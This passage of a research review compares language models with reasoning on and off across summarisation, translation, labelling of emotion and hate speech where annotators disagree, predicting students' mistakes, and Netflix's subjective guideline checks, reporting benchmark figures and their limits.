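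| Models | Text messages | Everyday spoken dialogue | Chinese customer service | Seconds per text-message summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 47.0 → 45.1 | 40.8 → 38.0 | 53.1 → 51.0 | 1.3 → 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2 → 43.9 | 41.5 → 37.6 | 54.4 → 51.5 | 3.3 → 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 44.9 → 43.6 | 39.2 → 36.1 | 52.4 → 49.9 | 2.8 → 13.0 |

The reasoning model scored lower in all nine comparisons and took four to seven times as long. It also scored lower on nearly all the other measures of similarity, and on long meeting transcripts. This agrees with Yuan and Zhang's finding that reasoning models' summaries look less like the references, but the comparison was somewhat biased against reasoning. Jin and colleagues put between 5 and 20 example summaries in most prompts and chose the number that worked best for GPT-4o. They also used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3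 and Qwen2.5-32B as judges, so these models were judging their own summaries against those of the reasoning models. Even so, the judges rated GPT-4o and o1 about equal overall.

Jin and colleagues' worked example is weaker evidence against DeepSeek-R1 than they suggest. In a short chat, Oli reports a car accident on Circle Drive while trying to reach the Circle Mall, and Pavel adds that nobody died. DeepSeek-V3 summarised this in one sentence. R1 used two, adding who told whom and that Katie was relieved. R1's summary is wordier, but it mentions the mall, as the human reference does and V3's summary does not. Jin and colleagues mark R1's note about trying to get to the mall as a possible hallucination (a statement that the source does not support), although Oli says this in the chat.

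R1's reasoning mostly restated the conversation. Judge models gave it high marks for relevance and logic but lower marks for drawing the material together. The marks bore little relation to summary quality. Training may help, as it did with chat. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason about conversations with several speakers matched strong alternatives on ROUGE and BERTScore and produced more faithful summaries of text messages.

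Comparisons of hallucination rates depend just as much on the measure. Vectara, which sells software that detects hallucinations, reports in *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3* that its detector flagged about four times as many summaries from R1 as from V3, although the models' median scores were nearly the same. The same detector flagged 2.4% of o1's summaries and 1.5% of GPT-4o's. But when pairs of judge models checked the summaries using a method from Google, o1 had the lower rate, at 1.00% against 1.49% with one pair and 0.90% against 1.39% with another.

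In a later and harder test with more than 7,700 articles, Vectara found hallucinations in over 10% of summaries from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. A strong reasoning model is therefore not automatically a safe choice for summaries, but the ranking doesn't show that reasoning caused the errors, because the models differ in many other ways.

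*HalluWorld* (2026) compared the same models with thinking on and off, though not on summaries. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer errors about facts stated in its input (1.7% instead of 3.7%) but more errors about what would happen next (25.2% instead of 20.1%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. If this pattern holds for summaries, reasoning would reduce errors about what a document states but increase errors in inferences from it.

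The best evidence from human raters on prompted reasoning in recent models comes from Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues. They used a chain-of-thought prompt that asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the three to five most important claims in a document, find evidence for each, and write a summary from the list. Raters preferred the human-written summary for faithfulness in 68% of comparisons with an ordinary prompt, 65% with chain-of-thought, and 64% when the models instead checked and revised a draft. For informativeness, the preference for human summaries fell from 71% to 66% with chain-of-thought and 69% with revision, but the models did worse on conciseness. The test used only 120 documents, so changes of three to five points could easily be chance.

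## Translating with and without reasoning

Turning on a general reasoning mode usually changes translation quality very little, and sometimes lowers it. Reasoning helps more when the model has a draft to correct, or when its developers have trained it to reason about the kind of text it is translating.

### How metrics score a translation

Most sentences have more than one good translation. "The committee put off its decision until Monday" could become "Le comité a reporté sa décision à lundi" or "La commission a remis sa décision à lundi". Because BLEU penalises such rewording, researchers increasingly use learned metrics, neural networks trained to predict human ratings.

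XCOMET, one of these, takes the source text, the translation and, if there is one, a reference translation. It marks likely errors and predicts an overall score, which researchers often report out of 100. MetricX, from Google, estimates errors on a scale from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), where half a point is roughly half a minor error.

Learned metrics handle paraphrase better, but they can still be badly wrong. In *DiscoX* (2025), a benchmark of long specialist texts in Chinese and English, a reference-free version of XCOMET agreed with experts' rankings only 34.7% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) found that automatic metrics do not reliably detect errors in idioms. These weaknesses matter because none of the comparisons below reports human ratings of both the reasoned and the direct translations.

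### Four models with reasoning on and off

In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) had four models translate English texts into nine languages. The texts came from WMT24++, a test set that covers literature, news, social media and transcribed speech. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which makes one of the models, Command-A-Reasoning. *Study Finds Generic Reasoning Can Hurt AI Translation*, an article in the translation trade publication Slator, is based on their paper. The table gives average scores on XCOMET-XL, a large version of XCOMET.

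| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A-Reasoning | 78.3 | 77.3 | −1.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.4 | 80.1 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 74.9 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 78.6 | −1.3 |

Reasoning lowered the score in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and language. The exception was Claude translating into Farsi. According to Rajaee and colleagues, people notice a change of 0.5 points about as readily as a change of one BLEU point, so Claude's average loss is probably too small to notice.

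DeepSeek-R1 lost between 6.5 and 8.9 points in Japanese, Korean and Chinese, but an average of 1.8 in the other six languages. Losses that large may come from failures such as text in the wrong language, rather than slightly weaker wording. *Translation with Thought* (2026) found the wrong language in 9% of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces it checked, but it did not check the translations for this problem.

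Slator also mentions an apparent counterexample. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only entrant with reasoning on, ranked first for most language pairs in a 2025 translation competition. The competition, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), covered 60 systems and used human evaluation for half of its 30 language pairs. The ranking shows that a reasoning model can translate very well, but not how much of Gemini's success came from reasoning.

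### What the traces contain

Rajaee and colleagues found that the models mostly used their reasoning traces to translate the text one segment at a time, in order. The models rarely tried another version or returned to an earlier choice. Reasoning traces for writing tasks show a similar lack of checking and backtracking.

To measure this, the team counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively". Command-A-Reasoning averaged 1.56 per trace, DeepSeek-R1 0.107, Gemini 0.012 and Claude 0.006. The count is crude because a model can compare two phrasings without using either word, and because the traces that Claude and Gemini return may be summaries.

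The team's more informative example is DeepSeek-R1's French translation of a news report about a politician who "can avoid confronting the issue for now". The trace gives "confronter ce problème" as the best translation, with no alternatives, and the phrase appears in the final text. "Affronter ce problème" would be more natural, because "confronter" usually means bringing people or things face to face. The trace also includes a plan to explain the term "continuing resolution" in French, but the final translation leaves it in English without an explanation.

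That second slip suggests that the translation does not depend closely on the reasoning. Bao and Carpuat (2026) tested this in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* by correcting errors in traces for seven target languages. Small corrections had little effect on translation quality, and larger ones had mixed effects. Better reasoning from another model did not reliably help either. Rajaee and colleagues found that inserting Claude's traces improved DeepSeek-R1's translations but not Command-A-Reasoning's.

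### Training a model to draft and revise

Rajaee and colleagues then tested reasoning designed for translation, which Slator describes as a workflow. They fine-tuned Command-A-Reasoning on examples of the workflow's steps, rather than just prompting a model to follow them.

To make the training examples, the team had a specialist model, Command-A-Translate, produce four versions of each of about 320,000 documents: a rough draft, a revision for accuracy, a revision for fluency, and a final translation. Fewer than 10% of the documents improved substantially between versions, because the first draft was usually good already. The team kept 28,000 that did. Each training trace contained the full draft followed by revisions of only the difficult sentences, and the final translation served as the answer.

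| Training given to Command-A-Reasoning | Average XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|
| None, reasoning off | 78.3 |
| None, reasoning on | 77.3 |
| Final translations without reasoning | 81.5 |
| Final translations with ordinary reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 81.6 |
| Final translations with drafts and revisions | 82.0 |

Structured reasoning through drafting and revising produced the best score, but most of the improvement came from training on better translations, which alone raised the score from 77.3 to 81.5. The reasoning added another 0.5 points, with gains ranging from 0.1 points in Hindi and Japanese to 1.1 in Arabic.

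Structured traces made more difference when the final translations in the training data were weaker. When Command-A-Reasoning's own translations were used as the answers, the model scored 79.1 after training on structured traces and 78.1 after training on its own ordinary traces. However, the structured traces still contained drafts by the stronger Command-A-Translate, so the model may have learned from those better translations instead of learning to revise.

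### Is it the reasoning or the drafts?

Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They compared six sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off in ten languages, and scores usually differed by less than 0.5 MetricX points. They then fine-tuned a small Gemma model to translate from English into Xhosa, using the same translations with different kinds of reasoning.

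Some traces explained how to reach the translation, in six styles modelled on the practices of human translators. Models trained on these traces scored about half a BLEU point lower than a model trained on the translations alone. Other traces came from multi-step translation procedures, most of which include complete drafts. Models trained on these did better than the model trained on the translations alone, by up to 3.5 BLEU points and 2 MetricX points.

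Zebaze and colleagues then used an automatic quality score to pick the best version of each sentence from the drafts and the original translation. A model trained directly on these versions, with no reasoning, generally did better still. It also used fewer tokens, because it wrote only the translation. One exception to this pattern was a procedure that translated short phrases from each sentence. Its traces helped even though they contained no full draft.

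The two teams still disagree about whether draft-and-revise traces help when the answer is already the best version. Rajaee and colleagues found a benefit with a model of 111 billion parameters, while Zebaze and colleagues generally found none with a model of 4 billion. Given the difference in model size, both results could be right for their own settings.

In *Please Translate Again*, Wu, Aycock and Monz examined a prompt that leads a model through a translator's steps of research, drafting and refinement. They found no clear evidence that the prompt's gains came from breaking the task down in this way.

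### When reasoning helps

Reasoning seems to help when a first attempt leaves something to fix or work out, such as errors in a draft or a pronoun whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. A strong model's first attempt at an ordinary sentence is usually good, and a reasoning trace that only describes the translation is unlikely to reveal the remaining errors.

The effects of reasoning on translations of ordinary text vary in direction but are mostly small. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) used the same WMT24++ texts as Rajaee and colleagues, but with 54 target languages and different models. Reasoning improved the MetricX scores of two Qwen3 and two Gemma 4 models by 0.13 to 0.39 points, equivalent to less than half a minor error.

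*Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (Li, Ji and Tiedemann, 2025) found a clearer benefit from reasoning when models corrected a draft. Qwen3 models translated without reasoning and then corrected their own work. For models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, correction without reasoning often failed to improve the translation or made it worse, while correction with a thinking budget of 500 or 1,000 tokens reliably improved it. The 32-billion-parameter model improved its drafts without reasoning, and adding reasoning brought no further gain.

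In direct translation, by contrast, quality barely rose once the token budget passed about 100. When Li and colleagues inserted the word "wait" to make the models continue reasoning, 55 of 64 scores fell. All the study's scores came from learned metrics and a judge model.

Models are less dependable at correcting human translations. Marmonier and colleagues gave them drafts by professional translators, and the models changed 87% to 99% of the passages, while human editors changed about half. The models were also more likely to change free translations than literal ones, whereas the human editors were more likely to change literal ones. Reasoning slightly improved the edited versions from both Gemma models and slightly worsened those from both Qwen3 models.

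Translation that depends on context is closer to the problems where reasoning usually helps. The French for "it" may be "il" or "elle", depending on a noun in the previous sentence. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on such cases and found that prompting them to reason helped the best ones, with larger gains for models that already did well without it.

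Specialised training can help too. Li and colleagues tested three models trained to reason about metaphors in literary sentences. The models' scores on similar sentences rose as the reasoning budget increased to about 500 tokens, but longer reasoning did not consistently improve scores on other literary texts.

*The Price of Reasoning* (Jungo and An, 2026) studied Swiss legal translation. Jungo and An trained two Qwen3.5 models with GRPO, rewarding translations that shared character sequences with a reference translation. They switched reasoning on or off separately in training and in use. COMET is a learned metric related to XCOMET. The last column is the total output divided by the roughly 18,100 test sentences.

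| Reasoning in training | Reasoning in use | COMET, 4B model | COMET, 9B model | Tokens per sentence, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 79.09 | 81.66 | 58 |
| No | Yes | 81.05 | 82.32 | 1,142 |
| Yes | No | 78.61 | 80.80 | 110 |
| Yes | Yes | 82.05 | 82.50 | 346 |

Both models scored higher when they reasoned while translating, even if they had been trained without reasoning. Training them with reasoning raised the scores a little further and cut the 9B model's output by 70%. That model still wrote six times as many tokens as it did with no reasoning in training or use, for a gain of 0.84 points. A larger model without reasoning may be better value than a smaller one with it. The 9B model without reasoning came within 0.4 points of the 4B model with it, and translating the test set cost an estimated $0.09 instead of $0.24.

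*Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning off because the model's reasoning traces often took thousands of tokens.

### An idiom translated in three ways

The table below is an illustration, not real model output. The English sentence, "Stop beating around the bush and answer the question," and its literal and idiomatic French translations come from Marmonier and colleagues. The intermediate text is invented.

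| Procedure | Text before the answer | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | Arrête de battre autour du buisson et réponds à la question. |
| Generic reasoning | The tone is informal, so use "tu". "Beating around the bush" is "battre autour du buisson". "Answer the question" is "réponds à la question". | Arrête de battre autour du buisson et réponds à la question. |
| Draft and revise | Draft: "Arrête de battre autour du buisson..." Accuracy: there is no real bush, and the phrase means avoiding the subject, so "Arrête d'éviter le sujet..." Fluency: French has an idiom for this, "tourner autour du pot". | Arrête de tourner autour du pot et réponds à la question. |

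The generic reasoning adds tokens but keeps the mistake, because it only describes the word-for-word translation. The accuracy step corrects the meaning, and the fluency step produces a natural French equivalent. Many current models would probably translate such a common idiom correctly on the first attempt, so neither longer procedure would be worth the extra tokens.

Marmonier and colleagues' measurements are broadly consistent with this. For three of four models, turning reasoning on did not significantly change how literal the translations were, while repeatedly asking models to improve their own translations made the translations steadily less literal. Freer translations aren't always better, though, and revision could also replace a good idiom with a literal phrase.

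### Long documents

A model may summarise a long document instead of translating it. The 200 texts in *DiscoX* average about 1,700 tokens, and a system of judge models scores each translation out of 100. The non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 59.66 and the separately trained thinking version scored 49.97. In one example, a passage explained how different teams deal with technical incidents. The non-thinking version translated it in full and scored 71, while the thinking version compressed it into a single sentence and scored 14.

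DiscoX later repeated the test with more detailed instructions and a different judge model. The gap between the Qwen3 versions narrowed from 9.7 to 6.6 points, and DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 3.5 points below DeepSeek-V3, scored 18 points above it. Because the instructions and the judge changed at the same time, the cause is uncertain, but unclear instructions may explain part of the original loss. A developer who uses a reasoning model for long documents should probably tell it to translate every sentence and check that nothing is missing.

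## Labelling emotion and hate speech, where people disagree

How reasoning affects emotion and hate speech labelling depends on what the model has to predict. Reasoning usually helps a model choose one emotion from a long list. When asked to predict how people will split between labels, reasoning models do fairly well on ordinary posts but are often too confident in one label on posts that divide people.

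### Why disagreement can be information

Suppose five people read a post that mocks "the left", and three of them call it hateful. One of the other two may have clicked the wrong button. Or the five may disagree about whether a political group deserves the same protection as a religious one, in which case nobody has made a mistake. A moderation team that knew about the split might want a person to review the post before removing it.

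Disagreement over hate speech labels can be partly predicted from the text, which suggests that it doesn't come only from careless clicks. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained DeBERTa-V3, a small text classifier, on 2,000 social media posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, where each post has several hate speech labels. On new posts, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55. For people's preferences between chatbot replies, the same method reached a correlation of only 0.02, so disagreement there may be noisier or harder to learn.

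Training on annotators' disagreement may also help a model find subtle cases. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) covers arguments that leave something unstated. A model trained on majority labels found 60.8% of the implicit arguments, while one trained on the spread of labels found 70.6%. Annotators disagreed most about these arguments, and majority voting tended to label them "none". The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

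### Measuring a model against a split

For a yes-or-no label, p is the share of labels that are positive. The variance, p(1 − p), measures disagreement. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25, its maximum, when people split evenly. If three of five people call a post hateful, p is 0.6 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

A model can predict this share too. Ni and colleagues compare its predictions with the human labels in two ways:

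- Variance correlation is the correlation, over many posts, between the variance of the human labels and the variance that the model's predictions imply. A high value means that the model can tell which posts will divide people.
- Distributional distance is the average gap between the human share and the predicted share, so lower is better.

The table applies these ideas to three possible predictions for the post above.

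| Predicted share | Majority label | Implied variance | Distance from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Correct | 0.0475 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | Correct | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 0.24 | 0.20 |

If 60% of annotators apply a label, a prediction of 0.95 implies only about a fifth of the real variance. Predicting 0.40 gives exactly the right variance but puts the majority on the wrong side, and that error doesn't show up in variance correlation.

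Distance also doesn't measure whether a model can identify which posts are more divisive. Suppose the human shares for two posts are 0.33 and 0.40. Predictions of 0.40 and 0.33 have an average distance of only 0.07, but they misidentify the more divisive post. Predictions of 0.15 and 0.40 identify it correctly, with a slightly larger average distance of 0.09.

### Reasoning models on divisive items

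Ni and colleagues compared chat models trained with RLHF, the same models prompted to reason, and reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which they class as RLVR models. They used five model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. They ran each model with and without five labelled examples, and with two ways of obtaining the predicted share, for a total of 60 settings. The five datasets covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot replies, and whether a comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The prompts included the annotators' guidelines and told the models to consider possible disagreement.

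A model could either state the share directly or name the most likely label ten times, with the share calculated from those answers. Stating it directly gave the smaller distance in 98% of comparisons on divisive items, partly because a model that correctly names the majority label all ten times gets a predicted share of 1, even when the human share is 0.6. The results below therefore use stated shares.

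For each dataset, the team tested 1,000 random items and 200 divisive ones, on which the minority was at least two annotators and between a third and a half of the total. On the divisive items, the RLVR model had a smaller distance than both of the chat model's results, with and without prompted reasoning, in only 9 of 50 comparisons (18%). If the three methods were equally good, each would win about a third of the time, so 18% is poor, but less poor than it would be with only two methods. Prompted reasoning beat direct answering in 70% of comparisons.

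Averaging the paper's distances over all five datasets and model sizes gives a more detailed picture. Lower is better.

| Method | Random items | Random items, with examples | Divisive items | Divisive items, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 0.254 | 0.263 | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| RLHF, prompted reasoning | 0.235 | 0.243 | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| RLVR | 0.228 | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.264 |

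The RLVR models came closest to the human labels on random items. On divisive items, they ranked between the two RLHF methods when given no examples and last when given examples. So the evidence that RLVR-style reasoning worsens predictions of disagreement comes from the divisive items.

Models can also do well on this measure by hedging on those items. The human shares all lie between one third and two thirds, so a model that answered 50% every time would never be off by more than 0.17. Every average in the two divisive columns is worse than that. The RLVR models' results fit a tendency to make more extreme predictions, which reduces error when most people agree and increases it when they don't. Variance correlation, which a model can't improve by always giving the same answer, showed no significant difference between the RLVR and RLHF models on random items.

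The team also used the word "Wait" to make the RLVR models reason for longer. On divisive items, one extension beat the normal length in 60% of comparisons and two extensions in 57.5%, but neither result was statistically significant. Two extensions reduced the distance on random items in 72.5% of comparisons, but variance correlation and majority labels did not reliably improve.

To explain the results, Ni and colleagues read 40 hate speech posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions. R1 usually applied the guidelines literally, as if every annotator would do the same, while V3's responses more often covered how different readers might react. One post called the left "desperate to win midterms". R1 did not count the left as a protected group, but V3's response included the argument that people on the left might find the post offensive. V3 predicted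 the more even split for 35 of the 40 posts. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer makes a model focus on the less debatable parts of a prompt.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of RLVR. Of the five RLVR models, only R1 went through that training. The four smaller ones are distilled from R1 and also differ from the matching chat models in the rest of their training. The 40 posts are a small sample, chosen because the two models disagreed.

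Training on human labels worked better than any of these methods on the divisive items. ModernBERT, another small classifier, had an average distance of 0.156 after training on at most 2,000 items per dataset. But most teams don't have several labels for each of thousands of items, which is why they turn to language models.

### Before and after reasoning in the same model

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the answer probabilities of seven open reasoning models before and after each model's own reasoning, rather than comparing different models. Each test item had labels from 100 people. For most items, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the rest, they chose which of two explanations better fits a situation.

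Reasoning brought the models' probabilities closer to the spread of human labels in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy did not always improve. On one dataset, a Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, while its divergence from the human spread fell from 0.093 to 0.080. These models normally reason before answering, so their results before reasoning may be worse than those of a model trained to answer directly.

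The team then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On the same dataset, the choice of reasoning text accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy, but the choice of model accounted for 83% of the variation in divergence. If people split 60–30–10 over three answers, for example, the reasoning text largely determines which answer the model ranks first, while the probabilities of the other two depend mostly on the model. This qualifies the result from Ni and colleagues, because reasoning can improve the overall match but is poorly suited to setting the exact shares.

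Extra computation can also be used to generate several answers to the same question. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which systems predict how annotators disagree. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried three methods in their entry, *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*. They averaged several predictions, took a majority vote, and selected the single output that scored best. Averaging and voting consistently improved the results. Selection did not, although it works well in mathematics. Selecting one output may discard the variety that averaging preserves.

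### Choosing a single label

Many applications need one label per text, which suits reasoning models better. When Ni and colleagues asked for the majority label instead of the share, the RLVR models won 62.5% of comparisons.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, tested how models assign single labels at three levels of detail: positive or negative for IMDB film reviews, five grades for Amazon product reviews, and 27 emotions for online comments from the GoEmotions dataset. They used only comments with a single label, which probably removed many of the ambiguous ones. Each model ran with 0 to 50 labelled examples in the prompt, for 504 configurations in total.

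The study compares seven models with their reasoning mode on and off. It separately compares DeepSeek-R1 and four distilled models with related chat models, which differ in training as well as reasoning. The table gives the average change in F1, a classification score out of 100, calculated from the paper's results. "Best examples" means the number of examples that gave the highest score.

| Labels | Mode switched on, no examples | Mode switched on, best examples | R1 and distilled models, no examples | R1 and distilled models, best examples |
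|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −5.9 | −1.3 |
| Product reviews (5) | +0.5 | −3.0 | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| Emotions (27) | +4.3 | +3.4 | −2.2 | +2.0 |

Turning on reasoning made little difference on film reviews, where models already scored between 94.8 and 98.2 without it. On product reviews, without examples in the prompt, its effect ranged from −10.2 points for the smallest model, Granite 3.3-2B, to +12.2 points for Magistral-24B. Reasoning improved emotion labelling in 12 of 14 comparisons, and both exceptions were Granite 3.3-2B. Magistral gained the most, from 22.0 to 38.0.

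The paper's largest loss, 19.9 points on film reviews, is a difference between two models rather than between two modes of one model. Without examples, DeepSeek-V3 scored 97.9 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0, but with the best number of examples both scored 99.3. R1 can evidently tell a good review from a bad one, so some of the loss may come from a problem such as misreading the required output format. Huang and Wang blame excessive deliberation. In the outputs they examined, reasoning models often listed small flaws mentioned in a clearly positive review, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally changed the verdict as a result. They do not report how often this happened.

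For emotions, labelled examples helped more than reasoning did. These are average F1 scores for the seven models with switchable modes:

| | No examples | Best examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| Reasoning on | 36.7 | 41.7 |

Examples make the prompt longer, but input tokens are cheap compared with reasoning tokens. When the prompt had no examples, reasoning made each comment take 5 to 26 times as long. Using both examples and reasoning gave the best average score. The advantage of examples is slightly exaggerated, because Huang and Wang chose the best number of examples after seeing the scores.

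The pattern fits the decomposition theory from Nadgir and colleagues, since choosing among 27 emotions can be divided into more steps than choosing between two verdicts. A model might first decide that a comment is negative, then that it expresses some form of anger, and then choose between "anger" and "annoyance". But film reviews, product reviews and online comments also differ in length and style, and three datasets are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the number of labels.

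### Reasoning from several points of view

Extra reasoning seems to help more when it introduces another person's view. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) also extended models' reasoning with "wait", but added an instruction to think from a particular role's perspective. This raised four models' accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of opinion survey questions, by 1.3 to 5.6 points without training. In a pilot test on one model, the gains mostly peaked at about three extensions.

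They then trained models to reason this way with a method called MultiRole-R1. For each question, the model first proposes roles likely to disagree. On a question about immigration, these might be a recent immigrant and a resident of a border town. The model writes several lines of reasoning for each role, and the software keeps the role's most frequent answer. It then joins the reasoning of different roles into one long trace. They fine-tuned the model on 2,700 of these traces, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and varied wording.

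Only two of the test sets, GlobalOpinionQA and CALI, have correct answers that depend on the role. CALI tests how people from different cultures interpret sentences, and it was not part of the training data. The table gives accuracy before and after the training.

| Model | GlobalOpinionQA | CALI |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.6 → 49.1 | 50.3 → 70.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.4 → 49.1 | 60.8 → 71.5 |
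| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.8 → 54.0 | 75.1 → 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.1 → 51.7 | 73.4 → 78.0 |

All eight scores rose, a more hopeful result for reasoning on subjective questions than the one on divisive posts. The models were already reasoning before the training, so the result doesn't show that reasoning beats answering directly. Length alone doesn't explain the gain, since the fully trained models wrote an average of 658 words, compared with 1,573 after only fine-tuning.

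The scoring also differs from the measures of disagreement above because it checks whether the model gives the right answer for each role. A model can therefore score well without predicting how many people hold each view. For hate speech, this reasoning might help a model identify that a post will offend some readers, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it would predict that three in five would call the post hateful.

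### Tasks where deliberation makes people worse

Psychologists have found tasks that people do worse when they put their thinking into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) adapted six of these tasks and compared direct answers with chain-of-thought to test whether models have the same problem.

| Task | Effect of chain-of-thought |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters follows a hidden grammar | Worse in most models (GPT-4o: 87.5% to 64.4%) |
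| Match a face to another picture of the same person | Worse in all six models (GPT-4o: 64.0% to 51.2%) |
| Learn labels that include exceptions to a rule | Slower in all three models (GPT-4o: 2.9 to 12.5 rounds) |
| Spot a contradiction between two statements | Mixed (GPT-4o: 53.2% to 93.9% on one set) |
| Judge water levels in tilted cups | No significant change |
| Choose the best of four apartments | Mostly better (Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 50% to 62% on the closest choices) |

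Chain-of-thought hurt GPT-4o on the task with exceptions, where it had to learn labels for ten vehicles over several rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, and the licence plate identified each vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it had all ten right by the second or third round. With chain-of-thought, it still got only about eight right after 15 rounds, probably because it kept relying on the general rule. Explicitly telling it to match licence plates removed this disadvantage.

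The largest reported loss, 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models on the grammar task. GPT-4o scored 94.0% on 440 problems, and o1-preview, whose reasoning the team could not switch off, scored 57.7%. GPT-4o's own 23.1-point drop is better evidence that reasoning caused the harm, because it compares results from the same model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that some patterns, such as the fine details of a face, are hard to put into words. Contempt or sarcasm in a post might also be easy to recognise but hard to explain, and Ni and colleagues mention this kind of explanation for why reasoning could hurt. But Liu and colleagues' six tasks all have right answers, so they can't show what reasoning does when people legitimately disagree. The models are also old, and all except o1-preview used prompted reasoning. Half of the tasks produced no consistent loss, so human difficulty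 is only a rough guide to where models will struggle.

More recent results on social questions are mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), a common-sense test, extended thinking helped with questions about what someone means in a social situation but hurt on some questions with tricky wording or simple physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people believe or intend, and models failed more often when they reasoned for longer. Harder questions could have caused both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting thinking tokens reduced the failures, so the length probably contributed.

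### Predicting students' mistakes

Predicting which mistakes people make is similar to predicting how annotators will label a post, because the model has to set aside its own answer. Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) tested models on this in *Foundational ASSIST*, using records from a mathematics platform for schools. For example, many students add ½ and ⅓ by adding the numerators and the denominators, and choose ⅖. For each of 236 multiple-choice questions, models saw the correct answer and had to predict which wrong answer students chose most often and which least often.

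The table compares the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-Next-80B. It also includes two tasks in which the models received a student's earlier work and predicted the next response.

| Prediction | Instruct | Thinking | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common wrong answer | 47.9% | 40.2% | 35.8% (random) |
| Least common wrong answer | 39.7% | 20.5% | 35.8% (random) |
| Whether a student will be right | 54.0% | 55.8% | 51.3% (always "right") |
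| A student's exact answer | 35.5% | 38.5% | – |

The drop from 47.9% to 40.2% amounts to about 18 questions, so chance could explain it. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the drop on the least common wrong answer, which is about 45 questions and leaves the Thinking model well below random guessing. Worden and colleagues suggest that the model overthinks a task that needs only a quick comparison with familiar errors. But the two versions were trained separately, so the difference may not come from the reasoning itself. The Thinking version was slightly better at predicting individual students' responses, where it had a long record of earlier answers.

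## Checking text against subjective guidelines: Netflix and judge models

Companies use language models to check text against written guidelines, for example to decide whether a chatbot's reply is insensitive or fails to answer the question. A study at Netflix found that asking a strong model to reason before checking text this way slightly lowered most of its scores. But reasoning can make small models much better at choosing between two answers, especially when one has a fault that is easy to miss.

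### Netflix's four checks

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, tested models on four yes-or-no checks from Netflix's recommender:

- Query sensitivity: does a user's request break the sensitivity guidelines?
- Response sensitivity: does the generated reply comply with them?
- Text quality: does the reply's text address the request adequately?
- Title quality: does the catalogue title in the reply address the request?

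Human annotators labelled the test items using Netflix's production guidelines. Depending on the prompt, a general-purpose proprietary model gave only a verdict, an explanation followed by a verdict, or its reasons and verdict in separate marked sections. A proprietary reasoning model ran at low and high effort. The paper names neither model. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over five runs.

| Model and prompt | Query sensitivity | Response sensitivity | Response sensitivity, majority of eight | Text quality | Title quality |
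|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, no reasoning | 0.901 | 0.622 | 0.690 | 0.892 | 0.513 |
| General model, explanation first | 0.893 | 0.605 | 0.593 | 0.884 | 0.517 |
| General model, structured reasoning | 0.887 | 0.619 | 0.574 | 0.876 | 0.520 |
| Reasoning model, low effort | 0.895 | 0.564 | 0.615 | 0.882 | 0.503 |
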